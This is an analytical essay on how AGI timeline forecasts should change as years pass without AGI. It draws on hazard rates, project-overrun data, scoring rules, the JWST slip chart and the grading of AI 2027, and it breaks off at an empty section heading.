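Ruling out early dates can increase a forecaster's uncertainty. Lin, who used to teach introductory probability at Stanford, warns that the variance always shrinks for log-concave distributions but not for distributions in general, and gives a counterexample with only three possible values. In a similar example for AGI, a forecaster gives 98% to 2027, 1% to 2028 and 1% to 2060, so the standard deviation of her forecast is a little over three years. If 2027 passes without AGI, 2028 and 2060 become equally likely, and the standard deviation rises to 16 years.

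Bagnoli and Bergstrom list the normal, uniform and logistic distributions as log-concave. The Pareto distribution, whose tail falls as a power of time, is log-convex. The lognormal is neither, because its density is log-concave at first and log-convex later, which fits the table above. Its average remaining life falls at first and then rises. The early fall occurs because a lognormal gives almost no chance of arrival at the very start, so each year that passes brings the event about a year nearer. Bagnoli and Bergstrom mistakenly describe the rise as coming first.

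For heavy-tailed forecasts, the hazard rates at the two ends of the interval are a better guide than the variance. The last forecast in the table has infinite variance before and after the five years, but its 80% interval doubles.

### A fast and a slow hypothesis

Few people would choose a log-convex forecast deliberately. Many, however, hold two views at once. One might be that current methods will reach AGI within a few years, and the other that something important is missing and that finding it could take decades. Suppose that a forecaster gives each view a 50% probability. On the fast view, the waiting time is exponential with a median of two years, and on the slow view it is exponential with a median of 20 years. Then

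S(t) = ½ × 2^(−t/2) + ½ × 2^(−t/20).

Her median at the start is 5.2 years, although neither view has a median near that. Her 80% interval runs from about seven months to 46.4 years.

Four years pass without AGI, which had a 25% chance under the fast view and an 87% chance under the slow view. Multiplying each by one half gives 12.5% and 43.5%, so the fast view now has 12.5/56, or 22%, of the remaining probability. The table counts all medians from the original starting date.

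| Years without AGI | Probability of the fast view | Chance for the next year | Median | 80% width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 16.3% | year 5.2 | 45.9 years |
| 4 | 22% | 9.2% | year 16.9 | 58.1 years |
| 10 | 4% | 4.5% | year 28.8 | 62.8 years |

Over four years, the median has moved later by almost twelve years and the upper end by almost seventeen, even though the forecaster has only applied her original view.

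The combined chance per year falls because the fast view loses weight with every year that passes, as in Proschan's theorem about mixtures. *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) explains this effect using released prisoners. Suppose some are incorrigible, others have reformed, and each group's risk of reoffending is constant. The incorrigible soon leave the sample by reoffending, so the observed rate falls with time since release, and an observer may wrongly conclude that each person is becoming less likely to reoffend. In the paper's numerical example, 80% of the population has a 6% risk per period and the rest have a 1% risk, so the observed rate starts at 5% and falls towards 1%.

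A forecaster has only one arrival date to think about, not a population, but the algebra is the same with hypotheses in place of groups. It also shows when doubt will outweigh a hazard rate that each hypothesis says is rising. At any moment,

change in the combined hazard rate = average change within the hypotheses − variance of the hazard rate between them,

where both the average and the variance use the current probabilities of the hypotheses. If the hypotheses agree closely, the variance is small and the combined hazard rate can go on rising. If they disagree as much as in the example, the hazard rate on both views would have to rise by about 2.4 percentage points a year at the start just to keep the combined rate level.

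In one of Vaupel and Yashin's cases, the hazard rate rises exponentially in two groups, at different speeds. The combined rate rises, drops suddenly as the frailer group dies out, and then rises again along with the survivors' rate. A forecaster who thinks that AGI will arrive either around 2028 or much later might see a similar pattern. Her estimate of the chance per year should climb as 2028 approaches, then collapse once the period around 2028 has passed without AGI. Her interval should then jump to the range she would give for a much later arrival.

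In another of Vaupel and Yashin's cases, 5% of the population is immune at first, and the hazard rate for everyone else rises steadily. With the numbers they use, the combined rate peaks after about 44 periods, when the immune make up about a quarter of those who remain, and then falls. They use this to question the "seven-year itch", because divorce rates could rise and then fall with the length of marriage even if no marriage became more secure. In a forecast, the immune group corresponds to the hypothesis that AGI never arrives. Even a small probability of "never" is therefore enough to make the combined hazard rate fall eventually, however fast the rate rises if AGI is possible.

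This kind of widening has a limit. Once the forecaster is sure of the slow view, her interval stays 63.4 years wide, because the interval from a single exponential keeps the same width as time passes. All the extra width came from hypotheses already in her forecast. A surprise may also make her doubt that either hypothesis was right, but that is a different reason to widen an interval.

### How late real projects run

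Whether a long tail is realistic is partly an empirical question. There are no past AGIs to count, so the nearest large body of data comes from ordinary projects. *Overspend?* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2013) analysed 1,355 public-sector IT projects, which lasted 35 months on average and took an average of 24% longer than expected. That average doesn't rule out a heavy tail, because we can tell little from it about how late the worst projects were.

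Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, studied the worst overruns among 5,392 IT projects completed between 2002 and 2014, about half from US government records and half from companies. They could compare actual with estimated cost for 4,677 of the projects. The median project cost what its planners had estimated, but 495 projects, about 11%, cost more than twice the estimate. (The original article gives 26.5%, but *Author's clarification* (2023) explains that this is a share of the projects that went over budget.) The most extreme was a project with a budget of $1,500 that cost $425,000.

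The data also include estimated and actual schedules for 962 projects. Among those that overran by more than about 8%, the ratio of actual to estimated time fitted a power law. The density falls with an exponent of 3.3, so the chance of exceeding a given multiple of the schedule falls with an exponent of 2.3. About one in five projects that reach a given overrun in this range therefore end up taking at least twice that long in total (2 to the power of −2.3 is 0.20).

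For a project planned to take 12 months but still unfinished after 13, the fit gives an 80% interval for total duration of about 14 to 35 months, a width of 22 months. If the project is still unfinished after 24 months, the interval runs from about 25 to 65 months, a width of 40 months. The width grows in proportion to the time already spent. The median total duration is always about 1.35 times the time spent so far, so it moves about 1.35 days later for each day that passes, compared with about 1.7 days implied by Taleb's figures. The data thus support his claim that a late project's remaining time grows with its delay, but the tail is noticeably thinner than in his example, with finite rather than infinite variance.

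The evidence for the power law is weaker for schedules than for costs. For costs, Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that a power law fitted much better than a lognormal. For schedules, they report only that a test failed to reject the power law, so other shapes remain possible. They also cite Little's earlier study of 106 software projects at one company, which took twice as long as estimated on average and almost seven times as long in the worst case. A lognormal fitted those data. The interval widens far enough into the tail under either distribution, so the choice between them may matter less for whether it widens than for how soon.

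A mixture of different kinds of project could produce such a tail, just as a mixture of hypotheses does. Flyvbjerg and colleagues split the projects by size, type, duration and data source, and found similar power-law tails in costs in every group they compared. This makes a simple mixture of those groups unlikely, although projects may differ in ways that nobody recorded. Their explanation is that the parts of an IT system depend on one another, so trouble in one part can spread. They simulated a system of 300 components in which one random component overran and passed the overrun on to every component that depended on it. Over 5,000 runs, the total cost had a tail close to a power law. But they had built in two components with very many dependents, so the simulation shows that the mechanism could work, not that it caused the overruns in the data.

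The data contain only finished projects, which is a more serious gap for anyone thinking about AGI. Organisations rarely keep final figures for projects they cancel, so the true tail is probably heavier than the fitted one. The exponent of 2.3 also should not be applied to AGI, because an IT project has a plan, a budget and someone who can cancel it, while AGI has many competing developers and no agreed list of remaining tasks. The data do make it hard to defend a normal distribution as the default for how long complicated work will take. Judging whether the hazard rate for AGI rises or falls requires evidence about AI.

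### Width in years, relative width and "never"

So far, "wider" has meant more years between the two ends of the interval. A forecaster might instead divide the width by her median wait to measure her uncertainty relative to the time left. The interval often widens by one measure but not by the other.

| Forecast | Width divided by median wait, at the start | Five years later |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 2 years | 1.0 | 2.3 |
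| Lognormal, σ = 0.5 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| Exponential | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| S(t) = 1/(1 + t/5) | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| Fast and slow views | 8.8 | 4.5 (after four years) |

The normal forecast's interval narrows from 5.1 to 3.0 years, but the median wait shrinks faster, from five years to about sixteen months. The forecaster first expected to wait between 2.4 and 7.6 years. Five years later, she expects to wait between three months and 3.3 years, so the upper end is now thirteen times the lower end instead of three times. Someone planning a two-year research programme may find the second interval harder to work with, although it covers fewer years. The interval of the forecaster with two views is twelve years wider after four years, but narrower relative to the remaining wait, because she is now fairly sure which view is right.

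The better measure depends on the decision. Width in years matters more for choosing a length of time, such as how long a fund for AI research should last. Relative width matters more for deciding what share of the remaining time to spend on preparation. Anyone who says the interval "should widen" needs to specify which width they mean.

Both measures break down if the forecast includes enough probability of "never". Let N be the original probability that AGI never arrives. After time t without AGI, this probability has grown to N/S(t). Once it exceeds 10%, the forecaster no longer gives AGI a 90% chance of arriving by any date, so her 80% interval has no upper end. With N = 5%, this happens when S(t) falls below 50%, just after her original median date. If half of the last 10% in the first table is the probability that AGI never arrives, that forecaster's interval becomes open-ended at the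 end of 2030.

The interval can widen abruptly. Suppose that the normal forecast in the table keeps 95% of the probability and "never" gets the other 5%. The 80% interval is 5.7 years wide at the start and 5.3 years wide after five years without AGI. About seven weeks later it has no upper end, even though the forecaster's probability of "never" has risen only from 9.5% to 10%. She would give a clearer picture by reporting that probability separately, next to an interval for the date if AGI does arrive. In this example, the second interval narrows from 5.1 to 3.0 years over the first five years, while the probability of "never" rises from 5% to 9.5%.

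## Does a missed date, or a run of delays, show that the forecaster was wrong?

A forecaster can update her original view by conditioning on the fact that AGI hasn't arrived, but this doesn't show an outsider whether that view deserved any trust. To judge that from a passed date, the outsider has to compare her forecast with what someone else expected.

Suppose Anna gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of a given year, and Ben gave it 10%. The year ends without AGI. Anna had given that outcome a 50% chance and Ben had given it 90%, so it was 1.8 times as probable on Ben's view as on Anna's. This number is the *likelihood ratio*, the factor by which an observer should multiply the odds of Ben's view against Anna's. Someone who had thought the two views equally credible should now give Ben's 64% and Anna's 36%.

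If AGI had arrived by the date, the ratio would have been 50/10, or 5 to 1 in Anna's favour. For events like this, one arrival counts almost as much as three misses.

A miss counts against a forecaster by at most 1/S(t), where S(t) is the probability she gave to no AGI by then, because no rival can have given that outcome more than 100%. Even a rival who was certain that AGI would not come by the date gains only 2 to 1 on Anna. The forecaster in the first table put 10% on 2027, so if that year passes without AGI, the evidence against her is at most 1.11 to 1. For a forecaster who had said 95%, it could be as much as 20 to 1. The same limit would apply to Anthropic if 2030 ends without AGI and its "almost certainly no later than 2030" means 95%.

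### Five misses

If Anna and Ben make five such forecasts about independent events and none of the events happens on time, the ratios multiply to 1.8 to the fifth power, or about 19 to 1 in Ben's favour. But forecasts about AI are rarely independent. Five milestones due by the same year may all depend on the same new data centres and training methods, so one bottleneck can delay all of them.

Suppose Anna thinks there is a 50% chance that AI progress will be fast. Each milestone has a 90% chance of arriving on time if progress is fast and a 10% chance if it is slow, so her probability for any one milestone is 50%, as before. Ben is sure that progress will be slow. All five milestones then miss their dates. Ben gave this outcome a probability of 59%, and Anna gave it about 30%, almost all of it from the case where progress is slow. The ratio is 2 to 1 in Ben's favor instead of 19 to 1, and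 it was already 1.8 to 1 after the first miss.

This defence works only if Anna updates. After the first miss, her probability of slow progress should rise from 50% to 90%, and her probability for the next milestone should fall to 18%. If she instead says 50% again after every miss, while Ben keeps saying 10%, the full 19 to 1 counts against her whether or not the misses share a cause, because each of her later forecasts should already have taken the earlier misses into account. The same applies to someone who gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within two years and repeats that forecast every two years for a decade.

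Misses by different people can also share a cause. Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, estimated that three groups made about 70% of the forecasts in a well-known collection of individual AI forecasts: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people whom one interviewer had questioned in 2011 and 2012. He also suspected that two extrapolations of computer hardware, by Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, had influenced many expert judgements over the previous 15 years or so. If ten people took their dates from the same extrapolation and it fails, their misses should count as closer to one miss than to ten.

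### Scoring a forecast before the event arrives

Comparing two probabilities for one date uses only a small part of what forecasters have said. An observer can also score a whole distribution while AGI is still outstanding. Medical statisticians face the same problem when a trial ends with some patients still alive, and they call the unobserved dates of death *right-censored*. The usual solution is a logarithmic score:

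- if the event happened at time t, the score is log f(t);
- if it has not happened by time t, the score is log S(t).

Higher scores are better. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, derive the second line by making the forecast as coarse as the observation. They merge all the probability after time t into a single outcome, "not yet", and then apply the ordinary logarithmic score. Anna scores log 0.5 and Ben scores log 0.9. The difference is 0.59, the logarithm of their likelihood ratio of 1.8.

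A scoring rule is *proper* if no report has a better expected score than the forecaster's true beliefs, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a worse one. In *A Proper Scoring Rule for Validation of Competing Risks Models*, Guan (2021) values such rules because they encourage honesty, and shows that a logarithmic score stays strictly proper with censored data when an event could have any of several causes. *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* (2023) contains a proof for an extension of the logarithmic score to ordinary survival data.

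Researchers in this field were late to produce such proofs. According to *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (2022), they traditionally judged survival models by concordance indices, which measure how well a model ranks cases by risk. These indices don't help with AGI, because there is only one case. Some later measures were not proper. In experiments, Jonkers and colleagues found that a score can rank a wrong forecast above the true one if it fills in missing outcomes using the forecast being tested. Someone judging AGI forecasts should therefore not let a forecaster's own late dates determine how well she has done so far.

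The table compares the forecaster from the first table with a sceptic who gives AGI a 2% chance of arriving in each year that begins without it.

| Outcome | Forecaster's probability | Her score | Sceptic's probability | Sceptic's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AGI by the end of 2027 | 90% | −0.11 | 98% | −0.02 |
| No AGI by the end of 2028 | 72% | −0.33 | 96% | −0.04 |
| No AGI by the end of 2030 | 50% | −0.69 | 92% | −0.08 |
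| AGI arrives in 2028 | 18% | −1.71 | 2% | −3.93 |

The sceptic's lead grows every year that AGI fails to arrive, but if it arrives in 2028, he falls behind by a factor of nine. Until AGI arrives, the leader is always whoever gave the least probability to the dates that have passed, and someone who said "never" has a perfect score of zero. The scoring rule is still proper because the sceptic risks a large loss on arrival, but an interim score doesn't include that risk.

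A score also covers only the dates that have passed. Two people who give the same probabilities for every year through 2030, but whose medians are 2032 and 2070, will have identical scores until the end of 2030. Jonkers and colleagues prove more generally that even a strictly proper score can identify the true distribution only over the period that could be observed. They also assume that, given what is already known about a case, when observation stops is unrelated to when the event will happen. Stopping at the end of a calendar year satisfies this assumption. But a critic who scores only forecasts that have already failed has chosen them by their outcome, so their average score will be too low.

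### Events that resolve early

The opposite selection effect can make cautious forecasters look worse than they are. Suppose a forecaster rightly answers 10% to each of a thousand questions of the form "Will this happen within ten years?" After one year, perhaps ten of the events have happened, so those ten questions have been answered yes. The other 990 are still open, because none can be answered no until the deadline. Anyone who checks only the answered questions will find that the forecaster said 10% and the events happened 100% of the time.

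Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, demonstrated the effect by simulating 100,000 events whose dates followed normal distributions with varying parameters. Each event had a random deadline, and a perfect forecaster stated the true probability that it would happen in time. Lehmann checked her calibration at ten points in time. Her forecasts looked systematically too low at every check except the last, when all the deadlines had passed.

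He found the same bias in real data from Metaculus. His sample held 435,259 forecasts by 12,795 people on 2,018 events, covering all the yes-or-no questions with a verified answer in August 2024. For 35 of these events, or 1.7%, the deadline was still in the future. One was whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026, which they had done in 2021. Including these 35 events raised the observed frequency, for given forecasts, by 1.47 percentage points. An increase was certain, because an event can enter the data before its deadline only by happening, but its size is surprising for so few questions.

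His remedy is to leave out every question whose deadline has not yet passed, even if the answer is already known. This discards information, so Lehmann prefers to collect a probability for each period from the start, so that a forecast for the next thirty years also contains a forecast for the first five. The logarithmic score above can then use all of the information.

By most definitions, AGI is not in any such record as an early arrival. The bias is a bigger problem for narrower milestones. If AI systems pass a benchmark years before the expected date, the list immediately includes it as a case where forecasters underestimated AI, but a household robot that fails to appear is not listed until its deadline passes. A list of surprises in AI therefore tends to exaggerate how much forecasters have underestimated it, especially on questions with distant deadlines.

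### When a drift reveals bias

An observer can learn little from a single date, but forecasters who publish for years leave a series of revisions. If Anna's forecasts keep moving later, is she refusing to learn?

The forecaster should not expect her probability for a fixed claim, such as "AGI by the end of 2030", to rise or fall on average. If she expects it to be lower next year, she should lower it today. But her median date moves later for as long as AGI has not arrived, as the slip-speed formula showed, so a series of later medians does not by itself show that she was wrong.

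The no-drift rule is easy to misapply when AGI has not arrived, because it averages over all the ways the year might go, including those in which AGI arrives. An observer should compare a forecaster's new figure with the one she would reach by conditioning only on AGI not having arrived. For the forecaster in the first table, that figure is 44.4% at the end of 2027. If she reports 40%, the extra fall of 4.4 points reflects news or a change of mind. Over many years without AGI, these extra changes should average zero, and nobody should be able to predict them from earlier ones.

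The test works for probabilities but less well for medians. In a lopsided forecast, bad news can move the median much further than equally strong good news, so even the part of a slip that comes from news need not average out to zero.

*Forecasting Efficiency* (Nordhaus, 1987) applies the same idea to economic forecasts. An efficient forecast already contains everything known at the time, so each revision should be uncorrelated with earlier ones. In forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, Nordhaus found positive correlation in 50 of 51 tests, meaning that forecasters who had just revised upwards tended to revise upwards again. Forecasters who take in news too slowly, in several small steps, would produce this pattern. If AGI forecasters behave the same way, then when they push a date back by more than the passing of time alone justifies, readers have reason to expect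 another delay and to move their own estimates later still.

AGI forecasters have published far fewer revisions than economists. Suppose one forecaster's last five revisions all went the same way, after allowing for the passing of time. If each had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of this would be one in sixteen, which is suggestive at best. And efficient revisions need not be equally likely to go either way, because a forecaster can reasonably make many small moves in one direction and, rarely, a large one in the other.

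Forecasters can also change their forecasts too much. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) compares how much a person's beliefs move with how much their uncertainty falls. It defines movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability p, and uncertainty as p(1 − p). For a rational forecaster, movement must equal the fall in uncertainty on average.

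They illustrate this with two tosses of a fair coin and the claim that both will come up heads. The probability starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is ¼ × ¾ = 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the probability drops to zero and stays there, a movement of 1/16. If the first toss is heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, a total movement of 5/16 in both cases. The average movement is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty.

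In their 2019 working paper, Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than three thousand people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, their beliefs moved 20% too much, and people who moved a lot on one question tended to do so on others. Prices in a large betting market for sports events showed almost no excess movement. Since the economic forecasters revised too slowly and the geopolitical ones moved too much on average, we can't assume that AGI forecasters err in one particular direction.

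It would also take a long time to show that any one of them was irrational. For a probability that starts at 50%, the paper's strictest proven limit is a movement of 2.07, which a rational forecaster would exceed less than 5% of the time. Someone whose probability swung by 20 points every three months would add 0.04 each time and take thirteen years to reach that limit. A steady decline is even weaker evidence of irrationality. Falling from 50% to zero in ten equal steps produces a movement of only 0.025, a tenth of the expected amount, but the paper shows that very low movement in a single series can never rule out a rational forecaster.

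A series of forecast dates is even weaker evidence of error. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values, however erratic, could come from a rational person, because expected values, unlike probabilities, have no fixed scale. Medians have no fixed scale either, so a forecaster's published medians alone probably cannot show that she is irrational. To test that, we would also need her probabilities for fixed dates.

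### Slip charts

People often extrapolate a run of delays anyway. They plot the predicted date against the date of the prediction, draw a line through the points, and see where the prediction meets the present. If an event is R years away and its date slips by s years per year, the gap closes by 1 − s each year, so the event should arrive after

R / (1 − s) years.

If five years remain and the forecast date slips by half a year each year, the event arrives in ten years. The wait depends heavily on the slip rate, s. It is 8.3 years when s is 0.4, 12.5 when s is 0.6, and 25 when s is 0.8, and if s is 1.0 the event never arrives.

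The James Webb Space Telescope is a well-known example of a run of delays. In 1997 its launch was planned for 2007, and in June 2018 NASA moved the date to March 2021. The xkcd web comic *JWST Delays* plotted the planned dates and fitted a line to them. According to the explain xkcd page on the comic, the planned date slipped by about two thirds of a year per year along this line, which implied a launch in late 2026. The telescope launched on 25 December 2021, so the date slipped by only nine months in the last three and a half years.

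Applying the formula to the list of planned dates in explain xkcd, with the average slip since 1997, gives the following.

| Year of the estimate | Official launch year | Average slip per year since 1997 | Launch year by extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 2014 | 0.64 | 2024 or 2025 |
| 2011 | 2018 | 0.79 | 2044 |
| 2013 | 2018 | 0.69 | 2029 |
| 2017 | 2019 | 0.60 | 2022 |
| 2018 | 2021 | 0.67 | 2027 |

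The extrapolation was closer than the official date in 2008 and 2017, and much further off in 2011 and 2018. One large replanning moved it by two decades. The extrapolation also didn't depend on how much work was left. By August 2019, engineers had tested the observatory's separate elements and joined them together, according to GAO's *James Webb Space Telescope* (2020), a report by the US Congress's auditors. Delays from the years when much of the telescope had not been built were a poor guide to what could still go wrong.

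The official dates were not medians either. GAO reported that the project itself saw only a 12% chance of launching by March 2021, so missing that date was almost no evidence against the project's own estimate (a likelihood ratio of at most 1.14 to 1). But GAO's *James Webb Space Telescope* (2021) counted 88 months of delay and 95% cost growth over the project's longer record, which makes it hard to believe that the earlier plans were honest medians. Planners commonly underestimate how long their own work will take (the planning fallacy). For targets of this kind, a slip chart roughly corrects for past optimism.

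A median date may not need this correction. In the earlier eight-year example, the median starts five years away and slips by half a year for every year without AGI, so the formula predicts arrival after ten years. That is outside the forecaster's window, although she gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving within it. The chart shows how her median moves only if AGI keeps failing to arrive, and leaves out the chance that it arrives along the way. Moving her date to year ten because of this slippage counts the same delay twice. If a forecaster assumes a constant hazard rate, her median slips by exactly one year per year, so the chart implies that AGI will never arrive, although she is certain that it eventually will.

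### "Always twenty years away"

Judging by eye from a chart of older published AI forecasts, Muehlhauser thought that the median date had moved later by about a year each year and had stayed 10 to 50 years away. He suggested that people with no real idea when AI will arrive might settle on this range because less than ten years seems too soon and more than fifty seems overconfident.

The best-known evidence comes from *How We're Predicting AI*, in which Armstrong and Sotala (2012) reduced each of 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950 to a single date. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 were for 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 of the other 33. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. One explanation they discuss is that a date about twenty years away makes a researcher's work look relevant but is too distant to embarrass him during his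 career. They called the clustering weak evidence that experts prefer such dates, but concluded that the data as a whole gave strong grounds for more uncertainty about any AI timeline. They found no support for the joke that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the study had treated a spreadsheet column as recording whether the predictor was an expert, when it recorded whether the prediction relied on expert authority. As a result, several people, including Moravec and Kurzweil, were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed, so their finding that the two groups predict alike no longer stands. In a new analysis by Armstrong, 54% of predictions by AGI researchers were for 10 to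 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers and 36% overall. He still saw the predictions cluster, but the data were sparse and the window was wider than before.

The comparison with failed predictions has a different flaw, which AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains with an example. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000, equal numbers of people predicted AI in 10, 20 and 30 years. By the end of 2010, all three groups of ten-year predictions have failed, but only two of the twenty-year groups and one of the thirty-year groups have. Ten-year predictions therefore make up half of the failures but only a third of all the predictions. If people's habits never change, failed predictions should give shorter times to AI than predictions in general. The two sets looked alike, which if anything suggests that habits had changed.

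Comparing older and newer predictions directly is more informative. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* kept 65 predictions after removing duplicates and other doubtful entries. Those made before and after 2000 put AI a similar number of years ahead, but most were made within twenty years of one another, so this reveals little about long-run habits. The six made before 1980 all put AI less than 30 years ahead, noticeably sooner than later predictions did. But these six may not represent the field. In a survey of 63 computer scientists that Donald Michie published in 1973, the median estimate was 50 years, though the survey offered no options between 20 and 50. Public statements also tended to give dates roughly a decade earlier than surveys of similar people, and the best-remembered failed predictions come disproportionately from people who had something exciting to announce.

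Even if forecasters really did keep saying "twenty years", that would be weaker evidence of error than it seems. As AI Impacts notes, some reasonable forecasts look the same after time has passed. Someone who in 1956 held a constant hazard rate with a median of twenty years would have given a one-in-eight chance of no AGI by 2016. Sixty years without AGI would therefore count against her forecast by at most 8 to 1. That is weaker evidence than five misses by someone who said 50% each time and learned nothing in between.

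## How should late milestones move the predicted date?

A forecaster can check her forecast before her AGI date arrives if it includes steps along the way, such as benchmark scores, company revenues or the speed-up that AI gives programmers. The simplest way to turn late steps into a new date is to assume that the rest of the forecast will run as slowly as the part she has already observed:

arrival date = start date + predicted duration / pace.

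The pace is the observed speed of progress divided by the predicted speed. If a forecaster expected a milestone after ten months and it took twenty, the pace is 0.5, and her predicted arrival date moves from four years after the start to eight.

Lifland and Kokotajlo used this method to grade *AI 2027*. A forecaster writes a detailed, concrete trajectory and later checks whether events are roughly following it. If they are, she measures their speed and adjusts the remaining dates. If they aren't, she has no pace to measure. For example, the scenario had China's government consolidating the country's AI projects by mid-2026. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project counted that part of the story as a miss, which can't be expressed as a speed multiplier.

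### Measuring the pace

The first grading compared 15 numerical predictions with the situation at the end of 2025, nine months after publication. These were the main results.

| Measure | *AI 2027*'s prediction | What happened | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | best score 74.5% | far behind |
| Length of coding task that AI completes 80% of the time | two different curves | | 1.04 or 0.66 |
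| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion | slightly ahead |
| OpenAI's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 | 0.44 |
| Uplift: how much AI speeds up AI software research | | | 0.17 |
| Computing power | | | mostly on pace |

The coding-task measure has two values because the team originally published a graph with an error in it. Progress ran at 0.66 of the pace predicted by the curve on that graph, but was slightly ahead of a central trajectory from the team's model.

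Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the predictions within each category and then combined the categories, which gave 58% to 66% depending on the method. Their headline figure was 65%. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. They preferred the lower figures because they are most uncertain about how capable AI will be for a given amount of computing power, and other measures track capability more directly. That is a good reason, but the choice has a large effect on the predicted date. An event that the scenario placed at the end of 2027 moves to the end of 2029 at 58%, but only to July 2028 at 84%.

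Lifland and Kokotajlo revised the figure to about 75% in July, and the August grading gave a range of 70% to 90%. Some of the change may come from the method, because for August the team dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which had scored badly, and the late-2025 computing predictions, which had mostly scored well.

Averaging paces also assumes that strength in one area can make up for weakness in another, and nobody knows how far that is true of AI research. Suppose two measures run at 1.0 and 0.3 of the predicted pace. Their average, 0.65, turns a 33-month wait into 51 months. But the first measure alone implies 33 months and the second 110, and those waits average about 72. If AGI needs both, the forecaster should expect to wait for the slower one, which takes 110 months.

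### From a pace to a date

*AI 2027* placed the takeoff, from full automation of coding to superintelligence, in 2027. That year started 21 months after April 2025 and ended 33 months after it. Dividing by a pace of 0.65 gives 32.3 and 50.8 months, so the takeoff would run from December 2027 to June 2029, which matches the published range. At a pace of 0.75, it would run from August 2027 to about the end of November 2028.

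Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers to slow. They first set their model so that the takeoff would fall on the adjusted dates without this slowdown. When they added the slowdown, the takeoff moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The model leaves out AI's contribution to hardware design, which would shorten the takeoff.

A pace below one can also be consistent with the forecaster's own date. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) depicted a takeoff earlier than their own medians. If we take the middle of each year, the scenario's takeoff was 27 months away and Kokotajlo's median of 2028 was 39 months away, so in his median case he should have expected events to run at about 69% of the scenario's pace. Observing 65% would move his date later by less than three months. Lifland's median at the time was 2031,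 about 75 months away, which implies a pace of 36%, slower than the observed 65%. He could still have kept his late date if he expected most of the delay to come from later steps, which the 2025 measures did not test.

### Why a slower pace widens the interval

Suppose a forecaster has 33 months to cover and thinks the true pace is within a factor of 1.5 of her estimate, in either direction. If her estimate is 1, the wait is between 22 and 49.5 months, a range of 27.5 months. If her estimate is 0.65, the central wait is 50.8 months and the range runs from 33.8 to 76.2 months, which is 42.3 months wide. For an uncertainty factor k, the formula is

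width = (duration / pace) × (k − 1/k).

Halving the pace therefore doubles the interval's width in years. The width stays the same relative to the wait, because the latest date is 2.25 times as far away as the earliest in both cases.

These figures treat all 33 months as still to come. By the end of 2025, nine months had passed, and at a pace of 0.65 they had covered about six months of the scenario. The remaining 27 months of the scenario would take about 42 months at the same pace. Only those 42 months are still uncertain, so the range is about 35 months wide, narrower than 42.3 months but wider than the original 27.5.

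Better measurement of the pace narrows the interval. If nine months of data reduced the uncertainty factor from 1.5 to just under 1.4, the range would be back to 27.5 months. At 1.2, it would be about 15 months. The grading was probably not that informative, because the pace ranges from 58% to 84% depending on how it is averaged, which is a factor of 1.2 on either side of the middle. The future pace may also differ from the past one. A forecaster who learns that progress is slow, but not much about how slow, should widen her interval in years.

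### Evidence that moves only some of the dates

The pace multiplier stretches every date in a forecast by the same proportion, but evidence is often more relevant to some dates than others. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt explained how his forecast for the full automation of AI research changed during 2025.

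| | At the start of 2025 | After GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 25% | 15% |
| 2029 to 2032 | 25% | 30% |
| 2033 or later, or never | 50% | 55% |

His estimated chance of automation by the start of 2033 fell only from 50% to 45%. If he had slowed the whole forecast enough to cut the chance by the start of 2029 to 15%, the chance by 2033 would have fallen to roughly a third, depending on the shape of his forecast before 2029. In effect, he moved about half of the probability he removed from the years before 2029 to the four years that followed.

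He had thought it plausible that much larger training runs and far more reinforcement learning would produce a jump in 2025, perhaps to AI that could complete eight-hour software tasks half the time, but this didn't happen. Progress was still faster than before. The length of task that AI could complete doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 days over the longer record. But this was too slow for the earliest dates. For AI to complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028, the doubling time would have to average 96 days. He gave AI about a 25% chance of reaching that milestone by then, and expected that automating research engineering would probably take well over a year more.

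Greenblatt also saw a reasonable case for raising his chance of automation by 2033. A year of steady, fairly fast progress is evidence against the view that AI would level off soon after GPT-4, and makes it safer to extrapolate the trend. He decided that the missing jump outweighed this evidence. A forecaster who gave the steady progress more weight than the missing jump would have moved probability from both ends of her forecast towards the middle, and her interval could have narrowed while her median hardly moved.

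Later data fit the first half of his argument less well. He expected doubling times of about 170 days over the next two years, but a later online post, *METR Time Horizons*, put the recent doubling time at about three and a half months.

### Finding the part that failed

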